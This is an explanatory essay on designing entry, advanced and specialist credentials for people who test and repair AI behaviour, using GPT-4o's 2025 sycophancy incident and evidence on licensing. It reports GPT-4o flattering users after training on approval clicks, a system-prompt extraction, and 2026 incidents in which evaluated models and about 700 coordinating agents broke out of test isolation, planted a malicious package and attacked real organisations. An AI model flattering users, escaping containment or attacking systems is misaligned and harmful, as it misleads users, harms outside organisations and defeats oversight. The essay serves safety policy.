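# Tiered certification for AI behaviour practitioners: entry, advanced and specialist credentials

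## What AI behaviour practitioners do and what a credential can attest

An AI behaviour practitioner is a person whose work is to test, diagnose or change how an AI system behaves. The term is a working label rather than an established job title, and most of the people it describes call themselves evaluators, red-teamers, model designers or auditors. A tiered certification scheme would offer an entry credential for supervised work, an advanced credential for working independently and supervising others, and additional specialist credentials for particular domains, model architectures or techniques. Nobody appears to run such a scheme for the whole occupation yet, although several organisations certify parts of it.

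OpenAI has documented one case of the work in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

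OpenAI ran four sets of checks before releasing the update. Results on the standard test sets were good, and real users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user data, and later described that as the wrong call.

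By the Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that it had a problem, but the cause was harder to find. In the last stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but the company reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

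An outsider pointed to a different possible cause, the system prompt, which is the set of hidden instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and compared it with the one used after the repair. He found changes in wording that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt late on the Sunday night as a stopgap, so some of the changes he found may have been part of the fix.

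On the Monday, OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The record is weakest on whether the correction held, because the company published no measurements of sycophancy before and after it. OpenAI did say it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

The episode involved four kinds of work. Testing establishes whether a behaviour occurs, how often, and under what conditions. Diagnosis looks for the cause. Intervention means changing the model or its instructions, then checking that the change worked and broke nothing else. In reporting, the practitioner tells whoever must decide on a launch or withdrawal what she found and how sure she is. Reporting mattered here because the testers' doubts reached the decision-makers as a feeling, and the decision-makers gave more weight to the numbers.

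Practitioners now tend to do one or two parts of this work. Evaluators build and run test sets, sometimes on shared tools such as Inspect, a platform from the UK's AI Security Institute. Red-teamers try to make a model fail, mainly through adversarial testing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes this testing as designing difficult inputs, from nonsense to attempts to get round safeguards. Model-behaviour staff at the laboratories decide what a model should be like and judge by hand whether it is. Auditors examine systems for clients or the public, and usually have no power to change what they find.

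### The clinical analogy and its critics

The idea of a profession concerned with machine behaviour began in fiction. Isaac Asimov's robopsychologist, Susan Calvin, first appeared in a 1941 story, and Kuszewski later took the title for her own job. In *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, she described working at an AI laboratory, Syntience. When a system's learning slowed, she found where the process had broken down and changed the system's lesson plan.

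In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) turned the idea into a research agenda. They argued that AI systems were becoming too complex for formal analysis, and that psychiatry already had ways of handling a complex system from its symptoms. They wanted a catalogue of AI disorders modelled on the American psychiatric manual. They proposed treating systems by retraining them in controlled settings, by analogy with behavioural therapy, or by manipulating their reward signals from outside, by analogy with medication. They also warned that a treatment can do harm. For instance, deleting bad experiences from a system's memory might produce behaviour worse than the original fault.

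Five years later, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Healthy AI*, tried therapy on a chatbot. In their setup, the chatbot drafts a reply, a second language model acting as therapist discusses the draft with it, the chatbot revises, and a third model scores the conversation from 0 to 100 for manipulation, gaslighting and narcissism. The demonstration is weak evidence of a cure, because the therapy removed a trait the researchers had introduced by prompting the chatbot to be a little narcissistic. Lin and colleagues also cautioned against treating the system as a person.

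Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) gives the fullest version of the analogy. It lists 32 dysfunctions under seven headings, each with diagnostic criteria, presumed causes and possible remedies. GPT-4o's flattery would be close to "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which a system puts the user's perceived emotional comfort above factual accuracy. Watson and Hessami call the framework analogical and do not claim that machines suffer.

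In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) keep the idea of measurement but don't treat behaviours as illnesses. They want to avoid two opposite mistakes: dismissing any psychological organisation in a machine because it is a machine, and inferring a human-like inner life because it talks fluently. They treat sycophancy as a trait that can be measured by varying the conditions, for example by making the user confident and wrong. It belongs in a profile of the model alongside traits such as calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). This approach is also a proposal, but a less speculative one.

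The analogy gives practitioners a shared vocabulary and a sensible order of work, from symptom to cause to treatment to follow-up. But a label can be mistaken for an explanation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers to predict how a human reader of those texts would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing the text in the way its training data made likely. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states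 in them, and none had ruled out the second explanation.

The audit challenges the use of machines to learn about human patients, so it does not refute a fault catalogue like Watson and Hessami's. But it is relevant to diagnosis. Saying that GPT-4o had hyperempathy adds nothing to the explanation based on thumbs-up clicks, and it suggests a mechanism that nobody has shown.

Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish behaviours that come from the context, the text in front of the model, from those that come from the weights, the numbers set by training. Only the second kind persists in a fresh conversation, which makes the distinction more useful in practice than any syndrome. OpenAI's Sunday patch changed the context and its Monday rollback replaced the weights. Unlike a patient, a model can be restored to an earlier version or compared with an unchanged copy. Willison (2025), a software developer,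 thought OpenAI's account read like a good outage post-mortem, but for "an AI personality bug", and his comparison seems to fit the repair side of the work better than the clinical one. A credential can do without clinical vocabulary, and a title that sounded like a therapist's would also suggest to the public an expertise in inner lives that the holder does not have.

### The vocabulary of credentials

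People use the words for credentials loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who relies on one.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A body's statement, after assessment, that a person meets a set standard of competence | A welder passes a practical test, and the testing body certifies her for that kind of weld |
| Certificate of completion | Proof that a person took a course, which need not show competence | An employee sits through a fire-safety talk and goes home with a certificate |
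| Registration | Entry on a list of practitioners, with or without a test of competence | A private tutor adds his name to the town's list of tutors |
| Licence | Legal permission without which a person may not do the work | A doctor needs one before she may treat patients |
| Accreditation | A check that a certifying, testing or auditing organisation is itself competent and impartial | An outside body inspects the laboratory that analyses blood samples |

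Existing AI credentials show the first two side by side. O*NET OnLine's *Certified AI Practitioner (CAIP)*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, describes a certification that requires an exam, more than two years' work experience and renewal every three years. BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, launched a five-week, $3,000 course in AI testing and red-teaming in March 2026. Participants would receive a completion certificate and priority access to a certification exam that the firm expected to offer later in the year (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp*). An employer who mistook the completion certificate for the certification would be relying on an assessment that had not yet taken place. Registers of AI practitioners also already operate, and California has passed laws on AI auditors.

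### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a candidate's result would be across different questions, cases or assessors. If one examiner passes a diagnostic report and another fails it, the result reflects the examiners more than the candidate.

Validity is how well the evidence supports decisions based on the result, such as letting the candidate work alone. A test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a multiple-choice paper on the names of training methods might rank candidates identically every year without measuring whether they can find a fault.

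Watson and Hessami ran a small pilot that illustrates both. Twelve people read 20 short descriptions of AI failures and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the group's most common answer 83.8% of the time. Two self-described experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable reliability, though slightly overstated, since each rater's own choice helps set the group's answer and the kappa comes from a single pair of people.

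Agreement between raters does not make a diagnosis valid. One of the 20 cases was a March 2023 incident in which a fault in a cache, an ordinary software component, led ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. One of the available diagnoses was "Cross-Session Context Shunting". If every rater had chosen it, they would have agreed perfectly and all misclassified a software bug as a disorder of AI. Watson and Hessami accept that the validity of their categories still needs extensive testing.

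### Three kinds of evidence about a practitioner

A certifying body can ask what a candidate knows, watch her work, or look at what she has already done.

Knowledge of theory is the cheapest to assess, and examiners can ask every candidate the same questions. An exam can show that a candidate understands how a reward signal built from user approval might teach a model to flatter, but not that she would notice the flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI released an update that flattered users.

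Supervised practice is real work under a qualified person who observes it, corrects it and vouches for it. The supervisor can see the candidate's habits, such as whether she properly tests a vague concern or lets it go. But the evidence is only as good as the supervisor, and it covers only the cases that happened to arise. Someone could spend a year on a product with few problems and never meet a serious failure.

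A track record consists of verifiable results of a person's past work, and only it shows how they perform over years without close supervision. But credit is hard to assign. The testers who sensed that something was wrong with the April update were right, yet the launch still counts as a failure of the process they were part of. A colleague who approved a series of harmless updates would have a spotless record, possibly because there were no problems to catch. Much of the work also happens inside companies that will not release the details.

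### Existing credentials near the occupation

As of late 2026, there appears to be no credential specifically for AI behaviour practitioners that covers testing, diagnosis, intervention and reporting together, although related credentials exist.

The most established credential comes from the ISTQB, an international board for software-testing qualifications. Version 2.0 of its AI testing certificate focuses on machine-learning systems, including large language models, and teaches exploratory testing and red-teaming. It appears not to cover repairing a model's behaviour. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* exams already have two tiers, associate and professional, but cover only one branch of the work. BABL AI certifies algorithm auditors through a capstone project and an exam. Certiprof sells a certification, with a supervised exam, for managers who set limits for AI agents and monitor what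 the agents do.

The closest match by name is Tonex's *AI Model Behavior Forensics (AIMBF) Fundamentals Training*, which is advertised as teaching participants to distinguish the prompt, context and data causes of harmful outputs. It lasts two days, and its description lists no assessment. In psychology, Sentio University's *Free Safe & Ethical Use of AI Course for Mental Health Professionals* is little help either, because it trains therapists to understand and use AI tools rather than to find out what is wrong with them.

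ISC2, a certifying body for cybersecurity professionals, expects to launch another related certification, in AI security, in early 2027. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reported that ISC2 was looking for 3,000 volunteers to sit a pilot exam first. It may be hard to recruit that many AI behaviour practitioners, because their occupation has no agreed name.

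## Deciding whether to certify and what the credential should permit

The designer of a certification scheme first has to decide what the credential will allow its holder to do. It can be voluntary, in which case employers may consider or ignore it. A particular buyer or laboratory can also require it for certain work, such as a government contract or testing a model before its release. If the law requires it, the credential is a licence.

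A badly designed credential does more damage the more it restricts who can work. Employers can stop asking for a voluntary credential that tests the wrong things, but a licence with the same flaw puts capable people out of work, and fixing it requires a change in the law. A licence therefore needs better evidence behind it than a voluntary certificate does. The evidence from other occupations is more favourable to certification than to licensing.

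### What buyers cannot see

Suppose a hospital hires someone to check whether its chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, and she reports finding none. The hospital can't tell whether the chatbot is safe or the tester was unskilled. It may not find out later either, because a rare failure can take months to appear and the affected patient may never report it.

Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows much more than the other. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides it into two problems, choosing a good supplier and checking that the supplier keeps to the agreement. It also divides hidden qualities into "credence attributes", which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, and "Potemkin attributes", which they can't detect without inside information.

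Cihon and colleagues wrote mainly about AI systems and the companies that build them, but a practitioner's work has hidden qualities of both kinds. The share of existing faults she finds is a credence attribute, which a certifying body can measure by giving her more cases than any single client could. Whether she ran all the tests she listed in last month's report is a Potemkin attribute. An exam does little to establish this, because a competent person can still skip tests.

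A credential can also fail in its own ways. In what Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling, the holder doesn't meet the criteria for the certificate, perhaps because someone leaked the questions. In means-ends decoupling, the holder meets the criteria, but they are the wrong criteria. OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o shows how easily the second could happen, because a certificate in running the company's pre-launch checks would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped catch the flattery.

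The proposed remedies include assessing people repeatedly, using qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, keeping assessments light enough that good candidates will apply, and giving failure serious enough consequences that applicants take the criteria seriously. A voluntary credential can't easily attach consequences to failure, because an employer who sees no certificate on a CV can't tell whether the person failed or never applied. Most of the research behind these remedies concerns companies. Firms certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, tend to have the practices it requires, and firms with those practices tend to perform better environmentally. But well-run firms may also be the most likely to apply.

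### The UK government's comparison of three routes

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is the most explicit official attempt to decide what to certify. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It overlaps with AI behaviour practitioners' testing and reporting, but it also covers law and governance and involves less repair. The government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

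The UK government could not say how good AI assurance work was. Some certifications in AI assurance existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It then compared three ways to improve the situation.

| Route | What the holder has shown | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | A practitioner has the necessary skills and qualifications | Clients and employers can recognise skilled staff, and newcomers get a way in | It depends on training that is still patchy and on agreement about what the profession covers |
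| Certify processes | A firm carries out a particular procedure, such as a bias audit, to a set standard | Clients get more consistent work | It is slow, costly and hard to update, and firms tailor their services to each client |
| Accredit firms | An organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | Clients get a recognised mark of quality | Services vary widely and few suitable standards exist |

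The worry about cost came from cybersecurity. Certifying a product, process or system under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it was too expensive. The UK government also feared that certifying a process too early would imply that experts agreed on the best method when they did not.

It concluded that certifying people had the most potential in the near term. Assurance firms were struggling to find staff with the right mix of skills and had no recognised qualification to guide their search. They trained auditors in-house, partly because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. It also reported growing demand for a profession, but part of its evidence was a call for registration from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which keeps its own professional register.

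This reasoning has a gap. The government marked down the other two routes because the technical standards they rest on were unfinished, but certifying people also needs a standard, and the government said it was unclear what combination of skills assurance professionals require. Its preference seems to have been based partly on which missing standard it could develop soonest. It gave the job to a consortium, which was to spend its first year on foundations, including a voluntary code of ethics and work on a competence framework, and to consider certification or registration only afterwards. Auditing might go first because it is a relatively mature part of the field.

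This order of work also explains why the government thought it "may be premature" to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard at once. Nobody had settled where AI assurance stops and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work begins. A regulator would have had to draw legally binding boundaries between them.

Some of the rules may already exist in accountancy. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of technology policy, who welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics. She said that assurers could apply a general international standard, ISAE 3000, to AI, though people disagree about whether it would be enough. Accountants have an interest in that answer, but a certification designer could borrow from their rules on evidence and reporting.

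Certifying people doesn't by itself solve another problem in the roadmap, which is that assurers often can't get the information they need because companies worry about confidentiality or don't know what they can safely share. The access they need ranges from documents to a model's inner workings. A credential might be more useful here than in hiring, since a laboratory that won't give strangers access to its models might give it to people whom someone else has examined and can discipline. This would only work if laboratories agreed to accept the credential.

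### What the public says it wants

BCS would go much further than the government. In *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), it asks for professional registration to be mandatory for all public-sector technology roles, including contractors in the supply chain. It supports this with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults, conducted online on 6 and 7 August 2025 and weighted to represent the adult population.

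Of those polled, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to be on a public register and follow an independent code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. For AI roles with a high impact on others' lives, 82% wanted people to have chartered or registered status. Three-quarters said they would trust an IT professional more for being on such a register, including 21% who would trust them a lot more. When YouGov asked who should uphold standards, apparently allowing several answers, 50% chose an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator.

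The BCS poll is decent evidence that the public likes the idea of accountable technologists, but BCS goes too far in calling the support "irrefutable". It commissioned the poll, and it uses its web page about the results to invite readers to register. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that other people should have to register, and the comparison with doctors and lawyers makes it easy to say yes. The poll can't show that registration makes technologists better at their jobs, or even that people take any notice of it when they choose whom to hire.

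Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests on an American website where householders hire electricians, painters and other tradespeople. Tradespeople could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. The length of this delay was effectively random, so any jump in hiring when the badge appeared could be attributed to the badge. They found no detectable change, but a tradesperson's first customer review produced a clear jump in hiring.

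In a survey of people who had recently bought home improvements, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a provider. Perhaps customers assume that every provider has a licence, although only 61% were sure that theirs did.

Although the badge advertised a licence, the experiment was about signals, so it is relevant to voluntary certification. Its results are discouraging, but in the published version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. AI behaviour practitioners have no star ratings, and much of their work is confidential, so buyers might rely more on a certificate. Laboratories and government departments are also more experienced buyers than householders, though experienced buyers may prefer to set their own tests.

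### What happens when the law requires a licence

Farronato and colleagues used the same website to study licensing itself. American states set different requirements for the same trade, so they scored the strictness of each state's rules using fees, exams, minimum age and required experience. They compared similar jobs under stricter and looser rules. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness is roughly the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers (two exams and $206 in fees) and Rhode Island's for plumbers (two exams, $737 in fees and five years' experience).

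That step was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices paid. For jobs with a predicted price above $1,000, prices were 21.4% higher. Customers under stricter rules were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the site again.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and used a model of the labour market to add up the gains and losses. Licensing raised average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3% but cut employment in the occupation by 29%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License*. The overall loss was 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is its combined benefit to workers and customers.

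Workers bore 70% of that loss despite earning higher wages, because the extra pay made up for only 60% of what they had to invest in the required training. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset 80% of the rise in prices. Kleiner and Soltas thus found that the benefits of licensing are smaller than its costs, at least in occupations where states disagree about the need for it.

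The home-repair findings are weaker evidence against licensing people who test AI systems than they first appear. A householder usually notices a leaking tap, but a company may not notice that a model flatters users or behaves differently when it detects a test. Farronato and colleagues warn that their measures could miss dangers that customers don't see, and that even their large sample might not detect very rare but serious mistakes, which are the ones that worry people most about AI. Still, the findings aren't evidence in favour of licensing. Anyone proposing a licence for AI behaviour practitioners would have to show that its holders prevent rare disasters, which nobody has done.

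The occupation most like AI auditing is auditing in other fields. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on inspectors and auditors in areas such as finance, food safety and the environment. It reported that better-trained teams inspecting suppliers' factories found more violations. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

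Studies of licensing have had mixed results. Several found that changing the requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. A study of dentists found that stricter rules did not improve patients' average outcomes, and studies of teachers had conflicting results. Raji and colleagues concluded that the literature "strongly" supports training, standards and accreditation for AI auditors. They also concluded that accreditation through a professional organisation may be preferable to licensing, because they expected demand for AI audits to grow quickly and licensing tends to shrink the supply of workers.

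Their case for accreditation is weaker than their case for training. They use "accreditation" to mean the approval of auditors, including individuals, usually by a non-governmental body. Auditors needed some form of this approval in all six of the third-party schemes in their survey where the audited company chose and paid its auditor. Its wide use by regulators suggests that it may help, but their review cites no experiment that isolates its effect on audit quality. When approval is compulsory, as in those six schemes, it works much like a licence.

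### Whether exam scores predict better work

The best evidence that an exam can identify better practitioners comes from medicine. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by older patients. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is about three deaths per thousand stays. Readmissions within seven days were also 9.3% lower for patients of the top-scoring doctors.

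Supervisors had also rated the same doctors at the end of their training, but those ratings predicted none of the outcomes. This weakens the case for any scheme that relies on a supervisor's word, although the ratings were summary scores, and a better-designed assessment of supervised work might be more predictive.

In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) found much the same for the exam American doctors take to get a licence. Among 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital. Because the study compares only doctors who already have licences, it can help a designer judge whether the exam measures something useful, but not whether the law should keep out people who fail it.

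A third study comes from the American Board of Internal Medicine, which offers practising doctors up to 30 open-book questions every three months instead of one long exam every ten years. ABIM (2025) reported that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower seven-day death rate than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The study covered patients treated in the two years before the doctors took the assessment, so the scores reflected an existing difference and the questions can't have caused it.

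The organisations that run the exams were involved in all three studies. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* identifies the lead author of the first study as one of its researchers, and researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners carried out the second. This calls for some caution, but the results are consistent and the samples are large.

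Certification predicts patient outcomes less well than exam scores do. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* collects older comparisons of certified and uncertified doctors. One, of 101,251 patients with heart attacks, found that certified doctors more often gave the recommended care but that their patients survived no better. Another found that certified doctors' patients survived more often. Abulela and colleagues found no significant difference by certification status after adjusting for exam scores and other characteristics. One likely reason is that a pass mark groups someone who barely passed with the top scorer. A scheme that reported scores, or broad bands of scores, would give employers more information than one that reported only a pass.

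All these doctors had also finished medical school and years of supervised work before the researchers compared them. The studies support adding a good exam to that training, but they don't show whether an exam could replace it. Medical exam writers can also draw questions from decades of cases, whereas developers of an exam on AI behaviour would have to validate it on models that may be obsolete within a year.

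### Would certified staff have prevented the incidents of 2026?

The case for certifying AI testers became more urgent on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one of the models, Mythos 5, had placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

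Earlier that month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

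A misconfigured test sounds like a failure of individual competence. Someone set up an evaluation in which a model could reach real systems, and a good practitioner checks for such connections before starting. An examiner could assess this skill by giving candidates a test environment with one connection left open and seeing who notices. Someone who had learned to check might well have prevented some of these incidents.

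It is hard to be more confident than that. Frontier laboratories employ some of the most experienced evaluators in the world, so ignorance of the basics seems an unlikely explanation. The timing also points to weak monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detecting and stopping an escaped test takes alarms, network controls and someone with the authority to shut it down. A company has to provide these, however good its testers are.

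Evidence from other occupations also suggests that the employer matters a great deal. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 5% of the variation in patients' deaths to differences between doctors and about 12% to differences between hospitals, before adjusting for how ill the patients were. In a two-year randomised trial described in the review by Raji and colleagues, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they were auditing.

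For this danger, the UK government's second route may fit better than its first, because isolating a test environment is a procedure that a laboratory could have an outsider check before every hazardous evaluation. Certification has a smaller role. A laboratory could require whoever signs off the isolation to have passed a practical exam in it, which would make a named, competent person responsible for the decision. The incidents justify that narrow requirement, but not licensing everyone who tests a chatbot.

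### Who a credential would shut out

People with no official role have exposed some of the most important faults in AI systems. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition products without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. The Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit, an outside project, drew attention to the problem. According to Raji and colleagues, official testing had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt, works under a pseudonym, so listing them on a public register would be awkward.

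The outsiders whom Raji and colleagues describe are mostly academics, journalists and campaigners, many of them highly trained. Their record shows that auditors can be useful without official approval, though not necessarily without training. Still, a credential could hurt auditors who lack either. Companies already resist unwelcome scrutiny. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. If a credential became the normal mark of a legitimate tester, a company could more easily dismiss a report from anyone who lacked one.

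Licensing would make exclusion much worse, as the 29% fall in employment suggests. But credentials sometimes help outsiders. Farronato and colleagues cite research in which licensing helped minority or immigrant workers show their quality to customers. A self-taught tester with no famous employer on her CV might gain more from passing a respected exam than someone who already works at OpenAI.

A certification scheme should restrict a few roles to certified practitioners and leave the rest of the field open. The division below is illustrative, and no existing scheme uses it.

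| Work | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Probing a publicly available model and reporting faults | Anyone |
| Running prepared tests for an employer or client | Anyone, with the entry credential as a voluntary signal for those who work under supervision |
| Testing an unreleased model or examining its inner workings | Holders of the advanced credential, or others whom the laboratory has vetted for itself |
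| Signing off the isolation of a test in which a model attempts cyberattacks | Holders of the advanced credential and a relevant specialist credential |

Laboratories or their clients would set the conditions in the last two rows, and no law would require those conditions. They cover work in which a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part, or in which someone has to trust the tester with secrets. BCS's proposal to require registration for every technology role in the public sector is far broader, and the evidence on licensing gives little reason to think that the benefits would justify the extra breadth.

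The routes to the restricted roles also have to be open. Raji and colleagues argue that certification should extend to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists, because if only academics are admitted, they will mostly ask academic questions. For AI behaviour practitioners, that would mean letting anyone sit the exams without a degree or an employer's sponsorship, keeping fees low, and accepting documented discoveries as part of a track record. Laboratories would also have to keep reading fault reports from people without a credential.

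## Listing the competences and dividing them into levels

Before a certifying body can examine practitioners, it has to know what they do at work and which parts matter most. It usually learns this through a job analysis, a systematic study of the work. Without one, examiners tend to test what they happen to know.

### How a job analysis works

Behaviour analysis is a well-documented precedent. Its practitioners help people change their behaviour, and many of them work with autistic children. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB), an American non-profit, certifies them. BACB (2022) described how the board revised the exam for its main grade, the Board Certified Behavior Analyst.

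In April 2021 a panel of 14 certified analysts met online for two days. They reviewed the previous task list and data on certification and university training, then agreed on a new draft. In July BACB sent the 104 draft tasks to everyone who held the credential and asked them to rate each task's importance, criticality or frequency in practice, depending on the subject. Of the 18,945 people who opened the survey, 13,783 rated every task. In October another panel of 14, including four from the first, studied the ratings and decided how many exam questions each subject should get. The board approved the result in December, and the new exam began in January 2025.

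The second panel used the ratings as advice, and BACB gave no formula for converting them into numbers of questions. In BACB's *BCBA Test Content Outline (6th ed.)* (2022), the subject "Concepts and Principles" has 24 tasks and 24 questions, while "Behavior Assessment" has eight tasks and 23 questions. On average, the panel gave an assessment task nearly three times the weight of a task about concepts.

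One weakness of this method is that BACB surveyed only people who already held the credential, most of whom had studied an earlier version of the same list. They approved the new draft without adding or removing anything. The panel may have drafted the list well, but people who had learned the job from an earlier version would also be expected to approve it.

No AI behaviour practitioners hold a credential yet, so a survey of them would avoid this circularity but would have to find respondents some other way. Health and wellness coaches had a similar problem when they set up a national certification. According to *Advancing a new evidence-based professional in health care*, their survey asked whether the respondent was currently practising as a coach and excluded anyone who said no. A survey of AI behaviour practitioners could ask whether the person had tested, diagnosed or changed a model's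 behaviour in the past year. In *Leadership tasks in public health*, the researchers sent their survey to individuals and organisations and asked them to forward it. This is an easy way to reach a scattered occupation, but it favours well-connected people. In AI those would probably be staff at the large laboratories, so the designer should compare their answers with those of auditors and independent testers before combining them.

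No earlier task list exists to revise, so the work would have to start with interviews. Asking practitioners to go through their last case hour by hour would probably work better than asking them to describe the job, because people leave out routine work such as checking what a test environment is connected to. The interviewer should also talk to the people who receive the reports. A panel can then turn the interviews into statements of what practitioners do, each specific enough to rate, such as "measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees" rather than "understands sycophancy".

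The other problem is speed. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* gives five years as the longest acceptable gap between studies of this kind. BACB finished its analysis in eight months but waited three years to use it, partly to give universities time to adjust. It has since separated exam revisions from changes to its entry requirements, so it can update the exam more often. An AI scheme would need to update more often still, perhaps by repeating a short survey every year.

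### Turning ratings into exam questions

Some other occupations do use a formula. In *Peer Support Supervision Competencies*, a study of people who supervise peer support workers, respondents rated each task from 0 to 4 on three scales. Importance was how much the task mattered to doing the job well. Criticality was the risk of harm if the supervisor did not do it. Frequency ran from never (0) through every few months (1), monthly (2) and weekly (3) to daily (4). The researchers then calculated a weight for each task:

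weight = (importance + criticality) × frequency

The example below applies this formula to five tasks and a 40-question exam. The ratings and the length of the exam are illustrative.

| Task | Importance | Criticality | Frequency | Weight | Share of exam | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a prepared test set and record the results | 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 30% | 12 |
| Write new inputs to bring out a suspected behaviour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 22.5% | 9 |
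| Find the cause of a fault | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 17.5% | 7 |
| Check whether a repair has caused new problems | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 20% | 8 |
| Isolate a test in which a model attempts cyberattacks | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 4 |

For the first task, importance plus criticality is 6, and multiplying by a frequency of 4 gives a weight of 24. The five weights add up to 80, so the first task gets 24/80 of the exam, or 12 questions.

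The formula multiplies by frequency, which penalises rare tasks too heavily. Isolating a dangerous test, in the bottom row, has the highest possible ratings for importance and criticality, but it gets the fewest questions because practitioners do it only every few months. In this occupation, some of the rare tasks are the ones that can hurt outsiders.

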